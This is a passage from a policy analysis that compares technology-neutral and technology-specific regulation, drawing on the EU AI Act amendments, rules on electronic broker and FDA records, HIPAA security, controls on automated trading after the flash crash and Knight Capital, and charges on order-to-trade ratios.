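The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would start these rules once standards and other support were ready, or by final deadlines at the latest. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives those deadlines as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators kept the dates but dropped the link to the standards, so the rules will start then whether or not the standards are finished.

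The Parliament approved its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Developers of generative systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 got until 2 December to start marking the systems' output as artificial, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

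The amending regulation attributes the delay to missing standards and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities, but it does not explain why the standards were late. They were probably late in part because the standards bodies had the difficult task of turning broad requirements, such as human oversight and robustness, into technical instructions for systems as different as exam software and industrial machinery. Technology-neutral requirements that depend on such standards can run late for the same reason.

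Legislators also corrected the Act's scope because they decided that the old definition of "safety component" could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient does not have a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to put equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They also let the Commission limit duties that overlap with equally protective product rules, an issue that has been especially contentious for medical devices.

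The amendments also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The original list of banned practices had not named these uses, and the Commission had no power to add them. By the durability test, the Act lasted less than two years before its first amendment. Some dates were postponed because of poor preparation, but the new definition and bans are evidence that legislators had drawn parts of the Act's scope badly.

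### How different triggers age

A rule's trigger is the feature of a system that makes the rule apply. The trigger can be the system's technique, the computing power used to train it, its intended use or its function. Each type of trigger can become too broad or too narrow, but for different reasons.

| Trigger | Why it becomes too broad | Why it becomes too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Ordinary software adopts the technique | Developers get the same result another way |
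| **Computing power** | Cheaper chips bring in ordinary models | Better training methods keep capable models below the limit |
| **Use** | A listed field contains many harmless tools | Harmful uses appear that nobody listed |
| **Function** | Simple tools do the same job as complex ones | Harm comes from something the drafters didn't describe |

The technique a system uses is probably the weakest basis for deciding whether a rule about harm applies to it. The SEC asked whether it should limit its proposal to AI or predictive analytics, or distinguish deep learning from other methods. Such a limit could have excluded spreadsheets and any simple table of rules that steered customers the same way a neural network did. A firm could then have avoided the duties by replacing its neural network with such a table.

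Naming specific techniques in a rule is safer when little depends on the label. The amended AI Act lists technical categories to show which outside bodies are competent to assess which systems. The list includes a catch-all for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", and the Commission can update it. A mistake in the list could leave a system with an unsuitable assessor, but would not exempt the system from the Act.

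A definition based on computing power goes out of date fastest, although it is the easiest to redraft because only a number has to change. A definition based on use lasts longer, because fields such as education and policing change slowly, but it works badly for a model with no fixed purpose. A definition based on what a system does should last longest, because it doesn't depend on how developers build the system. Its main weakness is that it can cover too much, which is why the SEC's definition included a spreadsheet.

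Drafters can reduce that weakness by adding a condition about the risk. The EU ban on intimate images covers systems that their developers intend for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. The ban can therefore cover a general-purpose tool whatever its size or declared use. It has applied only since 2 December 2026, so regulators have yet to settle which safety measures count as reasonable.

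## Rules on electronic records, signatures and data security

Record-keeping allows the longest comparison between technology-neutral and technology-specific rules, because American regulators have written the duty to keep trustworthy records in both ways. Officials investigating a stockbroker or a drug maker rely heavily on the company's own records, so they need to know that nobody has secretly changed them. Someone can change a computer file without leaving the traces that altering ink on paper often leaves.

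### Write-once storage for stockbrokers

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets out how stockbrokers must keep records of their trades, accounts and business messages, many for three years and some for longer. The SEC had allowed microfilm since 1970, and in 1993 it proposed to allow optical disks as well. A laser wrote the data permanently onto the disk, so nobody could change it later. After brokers asked to use optical tape and CD-ROMs too, the SEC (1997) permitted "any digital storage medium or system" that met its conditions.

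The main condition was that the medium preserve records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", known as WORM, for "write once, read many". Firms also had to store a duplicate separately, index everything, track who entered or changed records, and arrange for an outside party who could download the records for regulators. A firm that chose anything other than optical disks had to give 90 days' notice.

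The SEC presented the rule as a standard that any technology could meet. The rule didn't specify a medium, but it required records to be unchangeable, as they were on optical disks. Investigators needed to be able to see the original record, and making every record unchangeable is only one way to achieve that. The SEC (2022) later explained that it had intended the rule to be technology-neutral but had been guided by optical disks, which were then the main form of electronic storage.

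The rule probably saved money at first, because the alternatives were paper and microfilm. The SEC did no cost-benefit analysis, but *Securities and Exchange Commission* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the industry's estimate. If 500 firms switched to optical storage, the 25 largest would each save $1.6 million a year and the other 475 would each save $250,000, for a total of $158.75 million a year.

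By 2003 brokers wanted to store records on ordinary magnetic disks, which are rewriteable. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed this if codes built into the system stopped anyone from changing a record during its retention period and nobody could turn the codes off. Passwords were not enough because they only made tampering less likely. A digital fingerprint, a value computed from a record's contents, was not enough either, because it would reveal a change but not restore the original. In 2019 the SEC added that software alone could meet the requirement.

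These interpretations let firms use new kinds of disk, but brokers' business systems still didn't fit the rule, because every trade changes the account records in them. Many brokers therefore copied their records to a second, write-once system that served only to satisfy the SEC. The SEC's staff seldom asked for these copies, because records in the business systems were easier to retrieve. They used the copies when they suspected tampering, which may be rare but is what the rule was meant to address.

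In 2016 FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in WORM format, in most cases for prolonged periods. The fines are evidence that firms broke the format rule, but not that anyone altered a record.

### The audit-trail alternative

Since May 2023, brokers have been able to choose between write-once storage and an audit trail. Suppose a clerk changes the price in a stored trade record from $50 to $55. A write-once system must prevent the change. An audit-trail system may allow it but must log the change, the time and the clerk's identity, and be able to reproduce the $50 version. The requirement applies only to final records that firms must keep, so a broker doesn't need to preserve every update to a daily list of trades before the list is complete.

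The SEC made two changes to its draft rule to remove assumptions about technology. The draft defined an electronic record-keeping system as one that "requires a computer to access the records", and the SEC dropped those words after a trade association warned that "computer" might not stay technology-neutral. The draft also required the log to cover "operator entries" and name the individual responsible, but a compliance firm pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. The final rule covers both human and automated actions, and requires an individual's identity only if an individual took the action.

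Using figures from trade associations that wanted the requirement abolished, the SEC estimated that a write-once system would cost a large broker $10 million to build and $1.2 million a year to run. It estimated that an audit-trail system would cost $1 million to build and $120,000 a year to run. On these figures, a large broker that switched would recover the building cost in about a year. But the audit-trail estimates are exactly a tenth of the write-once ones, and the estimates for a small broker are a tenth of that again, so they look more like rough judgements than measurements. The SEC expected only about 100 of roughly 3,500 brokers to build new systems, because most large firms could adapt what they had and most small ones would carry on as before.

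The write-once requirement did well on the durability test, lasting 25 years without amendment. But it needed a new interpretation after six years, and firms paid for duplicate systems for much of the remaining time.

### The CFTC's open-ended version

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and many other derivatives, also used to require write-once storage. In 2017 it replaced that requirement with the principle that firms must keep records in a way that ensures their "authenticity and reliability", and those with electronic records must have "appropriate systems and controls" (CFTC, 2017). The CFTC also stopped requiring firms to keep files in their original format or hire an outside technical consultant. It expected the change to let firms adopt new technology without waiting for another amendment. It predicted no added costs and some savings, but none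 of the 16 comment letters included cost data.

| | SEC, write-once storage | SEC, audit trail | CFTC, principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the firm must do** | Prevent any change to a record | Log changes and be able to recreate the original | Ensure that records are authentic and reliable |
| **How an inspector could test it** | Try to change a record | Change a record and ask for the original | Judge whether the controls are appropriate |

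Trade associations asked the SEC to copy the CFTC's approach. The SEC refused because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome". It argued that a duty to have appropriate controls might add nothing, since brokers already had to be able to produce their records on request. One industry group replied that the audit trail was not technology-neutral either. That is correct in that the SEC still prescribes a time-stamped log, but firms can decide how to build it.

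The two agencies' rules are more similar than this dispute suggests. The CFTC defines a record to include corrections and any stored data about how and when somebody created or modified it. When the CFTC explained the rule, it told firms that they still had to maintain a comprehensive audit trail. A firm that read only the phrase "appropriate systems and controls" could miss this requirement.

The CFTC's version also left firms less certain about what counted as compliance. One firm asked the agency to confirm that its storage method was acceptable, but the CFTC declined to endorse any technology. It also decided against publishing technical guidelines, after the only commenter on the idea objected that they would raise costs. Large firms can probably handle that uncertainty more easily than small ones.

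The SEC estimated that about 40 brokers were also registered with the CFTC as futures firms, so the two rules could in principle be compared within the same companies. But the SEC based its choice on the wording of the rules, not on how often firms had lost or altered records under each. The evidence that write-once storage was wasteful is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which replacement protects records better.

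### Electronic records at the FDA

In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted its own rule, known as Part 11 after its place in the federal regulations. Part 11 let drug makers and other regulated companies replace paper records and handwritten signatures with electronic ones if their systems met certain conditions. Companies had to test their software and document that it worked as intended (validation), restrict access to it, and keep time-stamped audit trails. Each electronic signature had to belong to one person and remain linked to its record.

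Part 11 was technology-specific in scope because its extra duties applied only to electronic records, although it named no product or type of disk. Other FDA rules already determined which records a company had to keep, whether on paper or on a computer. As companies began to use computers for almost everything, Part 11 could have come to cover almost all their records. It was unclear whether Part 11 applied when somebody typed a document on a computer, printed it and kept the paper copy.

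Companies complained that broad readings of Part 11 raised costs far beyond what the FDA had expected and discouraged new technology, with little benefit to public health. In February 2003, less than six years after the rule took effect, the FDA (2003) began to re-examine it, withdrew earlier documents and published draft guidance. *End 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion*, an article in the trade journal PharmTech, reported that many people in the industry welcomed the draft and expected it to reduce their compliance work significantly.

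The final guidance, FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), interpreted the rule narrowly. Under this reading, Part 11 generally did not cover companies that used computers only to produce paper records and relied on the paper. The FDA also said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, or to apply the rule to many systems that predated it. It continued to enforce other parts, such as limits on who could use a system and most of the rules on signatures.

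The FDA could relax Part 11 without leaving records unprotected because companies still had to follow other record-keeping rules. Ohm thought this kind of background protection was necessary before a technology-specific law could safely lapse.

Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA plans to amend 21 CFR Part 11 rules* (2003) reported that the agency expected to begin changing the regulation itself. More than 20 years later, the FDA still lists the 2003 guidance as final. Part 11 therefore still contains requirements that the FDA is no longer willing to enforce, and a company that reads only the regulation will be misled about what inspectors require. Dickinson's complaint that agencies use guidance to avoid formal rulemaking applies here too.

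### Signatures

Under Utah's 1995 law on digital signatures, the signer used a secret key to produce a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key could check the code. A licensed company vouched that the public key belonged to the signer. The method could show who had signed and whether anyone had changed the document since, but it required infrastructure that few people used. Utah repealed the law in 2006.

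The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers a typed name or a click on a button as well as a cryptographic signature. This breadth made the Act easy to use, but it only stops courts from rejecting a signature for being electronic. If someone denies having clicked the button, the other side still has to prove who did, which Utah's law tried to settle in advance.

E-SIGN also has a neutral test for records. An electronic record satisfies a legal duty to retain records if it is accurate and accessible, according to a letter to the SEC from the SIA (2003), then the securities industry's trade association. The SEC's write-once storage rule is stricter, but the SEC had already concluded in its *Commission Guidance to Broker-Dealers on the Use of Electronic Storage Media* (2001) that the rule was consistent with the Act. Brokers therefore still had to follow this specific storage rule after Congress adopted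 the neutral test.

### Health data and the case for more detail

The HIPAA Security Rule is the best evidence here against leaving the choice of safeguards to companies. The US Department of Health and Human Services adopted it in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. It applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors when they hold electronic health information, and it lets them consider their size, costs and risks when choosing safeguards. Some safeguards are compulsory, but others, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation may omit them if it documents why they would not be reasonable and adopts an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

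In January 2025 the department proposed a much more detailed rule. According to Bourque (2026), in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, it was responding to a rise in data breaches that affected at least 500 people. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of these breaches roughly doubled and the number of people affected rose more than tenfold, mainly because of hacking and ransomware. The department cited its audits from 2016 and 2017, which found that only 14% of the health organisations and 17% of the contractors it checked had substantially met their duty to analyse the risks to their data. It was also concerned that some organisations treated addressable safeguards as optional.

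The rise in breaches is weak evidence against flexible rules. Criminals attacked many industries more often in those years, and the department had no similar hospitals under a stricter rule to use as a comparison. The audits are more informative, although they were old and covered only about 200 organisations. An organisation that hasn't analysed its risks has no sound basis for choosing its own safeguards. But risk analysis was already compulsory, so the audits also show that organisations ignore firm requirements when they don't expect anyone to check. More detailed rules would make checking easier, but the department would still need inspectors to do it.

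The law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) describes the proposed requirements as prescriptive and strict. Almost all safeguards would become compulsory, including encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Organisations would also need plans to restore important systems within 72 hours of losing them. The department estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year. The 72-hour limit is prescriptive but technology-neutral, so it could remain useful as technology changes, while the requirements for particular security measures are technology-specific and may need updating as attackers find ways around them.

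The department had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but by July it had reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date to July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that the department has not abandoned the project. But such dates are only estimates, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out. The flexible rule remains in force. Even if the department meets the new date, its proposed list of safeguards will be two and a half years old when it becomes final.

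## Controls on automated trading

Trading controls have to work before an order reaches the market, because software can send thousands of orders before a person notices a mistake. Records help investigators reconstruct a bad trade, but only after somebody has lost money. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show what can go wrong.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the SEC and the CFTC on what happened next.

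Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, so it sold faster when the market was busier. High volume usually suggests plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, passing the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to a passage of the report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

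The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000, using manual trading and programs that considered price and time. By 2:45 p.m., orders to buy E-minis had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than those of a few minutes earlier.

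Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, although people often blame high-frequency traders for leaving the market. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The study covers only the E-mini, but it suggests that a rule limited to high-frequency trading would have missed the program that set off the crash.

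### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error to 2003.

In 2003 Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody reviewed the installation.

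When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running Power Peg without a working counter. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and in about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

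Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

### What each control can stop

Order-size limits reject single orders that are too large, such as an order for a million shares from a trader who meant a thousand. Price limits reject orders too far from the current market price. A size limit would not have stopped Knight's orders, because its trades averaged about 100 shares. Knight had a price limit, set at 9.5% from the best available price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212 orders.

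Credit and capital limits restrict how much a customer or firm can have at risk. Knight's software recorded the unwanted positions in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost at once.

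Message throttles cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a trader can send in a given time. They protect the exchange's computers as well as other traders, but a tight cap may prevent a firm from cancelling outdated orders when prices move suddenly. Some exchanges also charge traders for a high order-to-trade ratio.

A shut-off switch, which cuts a trader or program off from the market, is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to fix it while the software kept trading. Testing before release can find the fault earlier. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

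Most of these controls would probably not have stopped the mutual fund's program in 2010, because the program was working as intended. The company needed one that slowed down when prices fell.

### The SEC's rule for all orders

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to stock exchanges, and it covers orders from customers who trade under the broker's identity. Its scope is technology-neutral because it covers orders typed by a person and orders generated by software in the same way.

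A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access to the market. This is a principle, but the rule also requires some specific controls. The broker must set credit and capital limits, and block duplicate orders and orders with an unreasonable price or size, though it chooses the numbers itself. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

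The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the faulty system and no firm-wide capital limit that could block them. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and an employee had to notice that they were too large. The firm also lacked proper procedures for installing software and responding to accidents. The rule's general duty covered both old code and missed servers, so the SEC did not need a special rule for them.

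Knight had nevertheless believed that it complied. Its staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending software failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The rule's open wording left these judgements to Knight, which made them badly. But the rule explicitly required a capital limit, and Knight had not set up an effective one either, so more detailed wording would probably not have helped much unless somebody had checked compliance. The audits of health organisations found a similar problem with compulsory risk analysis.

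Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Courthouse News reported that the case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times the penalty, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to install good controls.

Firms may also comply with market-access rules in form only. *Squaring the speed of light?* (2016) describes a broker that met the legal requirements but kept the advantages of high-speed trading that regulators had left alone.

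### The German and EU rules for algorithms

Germany wrote rules specifically for algorithmic trading. Its High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013, before the EU had finished negotiating similar legislation (Cleary Gottlieb, *Germany Adopts New Prudential Rules for High-Frequency Trading*, 2013).

Germany's High Frequency Trading Act requires high-frequency traders to have a licence even if they trade only with their own money. *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014), published by the German financial regulator BaFin, defines high-frequency trading by three features: equipment that minimises delays, software that decides on orders without human intervention, and a high number of messages during the day. Foreign firms trading on German exchanges also need a licence, but a licence from another country in the European Economic Area can be enough.

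Other duties apply more broadly to algorithmic trading, in which software automatically decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Firms must set trading limits, test and monitor their systems, prepare for failures and document every change to an algorithm. The Act extends these duties to asset managers, so the duties could cover a fund company like the one in the flash crash, even though it was not a high-frequency trader.

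The definition excludes software that only routes orders to exchanges. This exclusion would probably not have applied to Knight's faulty system, which Knight called a router, because the system also split orders and so decided their size. But a simple router can also fail, for example by sending every order twice, and a firm that used only such software would escape the duties for algorithmic trading. The Market Access Rule does not exclude routing software.

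The most unusual part of the Act requires firms to label each automated order with a number that identifies the algorithm behind it. For *What is an algorithm?*, Coombs (2016) interviewed 20 people involved in carrying out this requirement. Surveillance officers at the exchanges told Coombs that their main problem was working out which algorithm had caused what, since one trader might run six strategies at once under a single identity. Speed was less of a problem because they could replay trading in slow motion.

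Regulators spent a year consulting firms on what counted as an algorithm. Some firms counted each if-then instruction as an algorithm, while others counted a whole strategy as one. The regulators ultimately defined an algorithm as the complete sequence of automated steps that leads to an order. By that definition, a program that a firm considers one algorithm could need 5,000 labels. Firms also have to issue a new label after a "material change", which they largely define for themselves. One firm had issued four labels since it started complying, while another issued thousands a year.

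The labels therefore can't show how many algorithms firms use. But surveillance officers said the labels helped them see how different firms' algorithms reacted to each other, which may reveal suspicious trading even if it doesn't prove intent. Coombs also found that compliance officers gained more authority to make traders explain their algorithms. They needed this authority because many firms could not document how their algorithms worked, which regulators had been shocked to learn.

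The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016) cites critics who doubt that regulators can track thousands of constantly changing algorithms. Coombs considers the benefits tentative, and much of the evidence for better surveillance comes from officials who had wanted the labels.

The EU later adopted many of the same ideas in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. According to *High-frequency trading*, a summary by the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, firms must test their systems and describe their strategies to regulators on request. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, identify automated orders and let members test their algorithms.

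### The CFTC's change of direction

The CFTC regulates the futures market, where the flash crash began. It asked for views on automated trading in 2013, and in December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes the proposal and explains why the agency abandoned it.

Regulation AT would have required controls at three levels: the trading firm, the broker that handles its account and the exchange. If one level missed an error, the next could still catch it. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, even though they held no customers' money. They would also have had to give the CFTC the source code of their programs without a subpoena.

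The CFTC received 54 comment letters, which included objections to all of these requirements. It held a public meeting in June 2016 and received another 19 letters, all of which expressed concern. In November 2016 it reduced the three levels to two, requiring controls at the exchange and at either the trading firm or its broker. It also changed the provisions on registration and source code. In 27 further letters, commenters argued that the rules were still too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls and would cost more than they were worth.

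On 25 June 2020, the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose three principles for exchanges instead, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The principles require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed". The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020.

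Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that Regulation AT had wrongly assumed automated trading to be riskier than other electronic trading. People can also disrupt a market, for example by entering far too large an order. Tarbert thought the proposal would have locked in a list of controls in 2015 while the market kept changing, and that exchanges understood their own systems better than the CFTC did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz believed all exchanges already had suitable controls, and called the demand for source code probably unconstitutional.

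Commissioner Rostin Behnam replied that the new principles would change nothing if exchanges already had suitable controls. He also worried that, because the CFTC had left terms such as "market disruption" undefined, it could decide after an accident what an exchange should have done. Behnam did not see the dispute as simply one between principles and prescriptive rules, because the CFTC had described Regulation AT as principles-based too. Some commenters, including the campaign group Better Markets, had even found it too principles-based.

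Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, supported publishing the new principles for comment but not withdrawing Regulation AT. He accepted that parts of Regulation AT may have gone too far, but wanted controls at several stages, including the firms where orders begin. A CFTC rule already required exchanges to have controls against market disruptions. Berkovitz argued that if that rule was not enough, exchanges needed more detail. This is a good argument because the CFTC justified the new principles by saying that exchanges would benefit from "further clarity".

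Tarbert had the better argument about scope. About 96% of futures trading was electronic, so a rule for electronic orders covers almost all of it, including orders that people mistype. But the CFTC could have kept that broad scope and still required specific controls, or put duties on trading firms as well as exchanges.

| | Orders covered | Who must have controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Market Access Rule** | All orders through a broker's market access | Broker |
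| **German Act and MiFID II** | Mainly orders with a feature decided by software | Trading firm and exchange |
| **Regulation AT, 2016 version (withdrawn)** | Automated orders | Exchange, and trading firm or its broker |
| **CFTC principles** | All electronic orders | Exchange |

### What happened under the rules

In September and October 2019, while Regulation AT was still a proposal, message traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for sending too many messages and disconnected repeat offenders. Behnam argued that the CFTC could have prevented the surge by requiring controls such as message limits. But the exchange seems to have had message limits already, so requiring them might have made little difference unless the CFTC had also specified how strict they should be.

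Nordic markets had a flash crash in 2022, more than four years after MiFID II began to apply. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* explains that the crash led national regulators and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. The findings informed ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Although MiFID II's rules were detailed and technology-specific, national regulators had supervised pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing in different ways, as ESMA acknowledged when it published the briefing.

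ESMA's briefing also clarifies that trading is algorithmic if software decides any feature of an order, even when a person intervenes, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that neither MiFID II nor its detailed rules on algorithms mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's effect on their algorithms in yearly self-assessments. Because this definition of algorithmic trading depends on what the software does, it can cover AI without an amendment.

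Britain kept much of MiFID II after leaving the EU, and its regulator has also found weaknesses. In November 2026 it warned banks about control failures that had led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

In *The German High-Frequency Trading Act*, Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2015) studied the Act's implications for market quality, which includes trading costs and how easily people can buy or sell. Such a study can help show whether a rule makes everyday trading more expensive. It is much less useful for judging whether the rule prevents crashes, because crashes are so rare.

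Nobody can rank these regulatory designs by counting trading accidents. The Market Access Rule covers American shares, the CFTC principles cover American futures, and the European rules cover different exchanges with different traders. Regulation AT never took effect, so it has no results. Germany introduced licences, labels, testing and trading limits within six months, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The designs also put duties on different firms, so a difference in results might not be due to whether the rule named a technology.

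Firms were also improving their controls for their own reasons. Quintenz cited FIA surveys that found widespread use of price limits and trading halts since 2010. The FIA represents the industry, but if its surveys are right, some kinds of accident may have become rarer regardless of which design regulators chose.

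## Charges on high order-to-trade ratios

Charges on high order-to-trade ratios are easier to test than controls meant to prevent crashes. They affect trading every day, and each began on a known date, so researchers can compare trading before and after the charge took effect.

High-frequency traders send enormous numbers of orders and cancel most of them. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) cites an SEC figure that traders cancelled 96.8% of orders in American stock markets in 2013 before anyone traded on them. These messages strain exchanges' computers, and some are meant to deceive. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand and cancels them before anyone can accept. Because a cancelled order looks the same whether or not the trader meant to deceive anyone, some exchanges charge traders with high order-to-trade ratios, using the ratio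 as a measurable proxy for the conduct they want to discourage. Most of these charges apply to people as well as software, but a person could hardly enter enough orders by hand to be charged.

### Calculating the charge

The simplest version has one threshold:

charge = fee per message × (messages − threshold × trades)

A trader whose ratio is below the threshold pays nothing. The Oslo Stock Exchange set the threshold at 70 messages per trade, measured monthly, and charged 0.05 Norwegian kroner (NOK) for each message above it. A trader that made 1,000 trades in a month could therefore send 70,000 messages free. If it sent 100,000, it would pay NOK 1,500 for the other 30,000.

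Each extra trade allows 70 more free messages, so a trader might make tiny trades just to avoid the charge. To prevent this, the Oslo exchange ignored trades worth less than NOK 500 and counted an order filled in several pieces as one trade.

### Two studies of the Italian charge

Italy's stock exchange introduced its charge on 2 April 2012 at the request of Consob, the national regulator. Consob's head told the Italian Senate that high-frequency traders' sudden cancellations could mislead other investors and make manipulation easier. The exchange calculated the ratio daily and counted every order. Firms paid 1 cent for each order above a ratio of 100, 2 cents above 500 and 2.5 cents above 1,000, up to €1,000 a day.

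Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, over the two months before and the two months after the charge began. Depth, the value of shares on offer, fell by about 20% at the best prices (about 40% for large companies) and by about 30% across the five best price levels. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, did not change significantly. Somebody buying a few shares therefore paid much the same as before, but a large buyer used up the best offers sooner and pushed up the price. The average effect of a trade on the price rose by about 45%.

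The traders who withdrew were probably market makers, who offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the spread. They have to revise their offers whenever prices move, so they send many messages for each trade. Friederich and Payne cite research on the Nordic exchange operator Nasdaq OMX, where market making accounted for over 80% of high-frequency traders' orders. Depth also fell when the researchers included rival exchanges, so the Italian offers had not simply moved elsewhere.

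The charge had this effect although hardly any firms paid it. Only about seven of the exchange's roughly 90 member firms had averaged ratios above 100. After the charge began, the market's average ratio dropped from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and revenue from the charge fell almost to zero. Friederich and Payne suspect that these few firms feared stricter rules more than paying €1,000 a day.

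Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, compared 100 Italian stocks with 120 German ones from 2011 to 2013 and found that the same charge had no meaningful effect on liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. These results match Friederich and Payne's on spreads, but Capelle-Blancard did not measure depth, where Friederich and Payne found the greatest damage.

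The length of the study may also matter. Capelle-Blancard found that the value of trading fell in the four months around the start of the charge, but this effect disappeared over the longer period, possibly because traders adapted. But Friederich and Payne got the same results when they followed the market for four months after the charge instead of two, so any recovery probably took more than four months.

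The German comparison group is a bigger problem because Germany's main exchange introduced a similar charge in 2012 and the German High Frequency Trading Act took effect in 2013. If these measures also reduced liquidity in Germany, comparing the two countries would understate the Italian effect. Friederich and Payne's comparison group also included German stocks, but alongside stocks from four other countries and over a much shorter period.

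Capelle-Blancard's estimates were also imprecise. For large Italian companies, the amount of trading needed to move the share price by 1% fell by an estimated €16 million, against an average of about €85 million. The margin of error ran from a fall of roughly €39 million to a rise of €7 million, so the study could not rule out a large loss of liquidity. It found a clear rise in volatility after the charge, but this may be due to the eurozone debt crisis, which hit Italy much harder than Germany.

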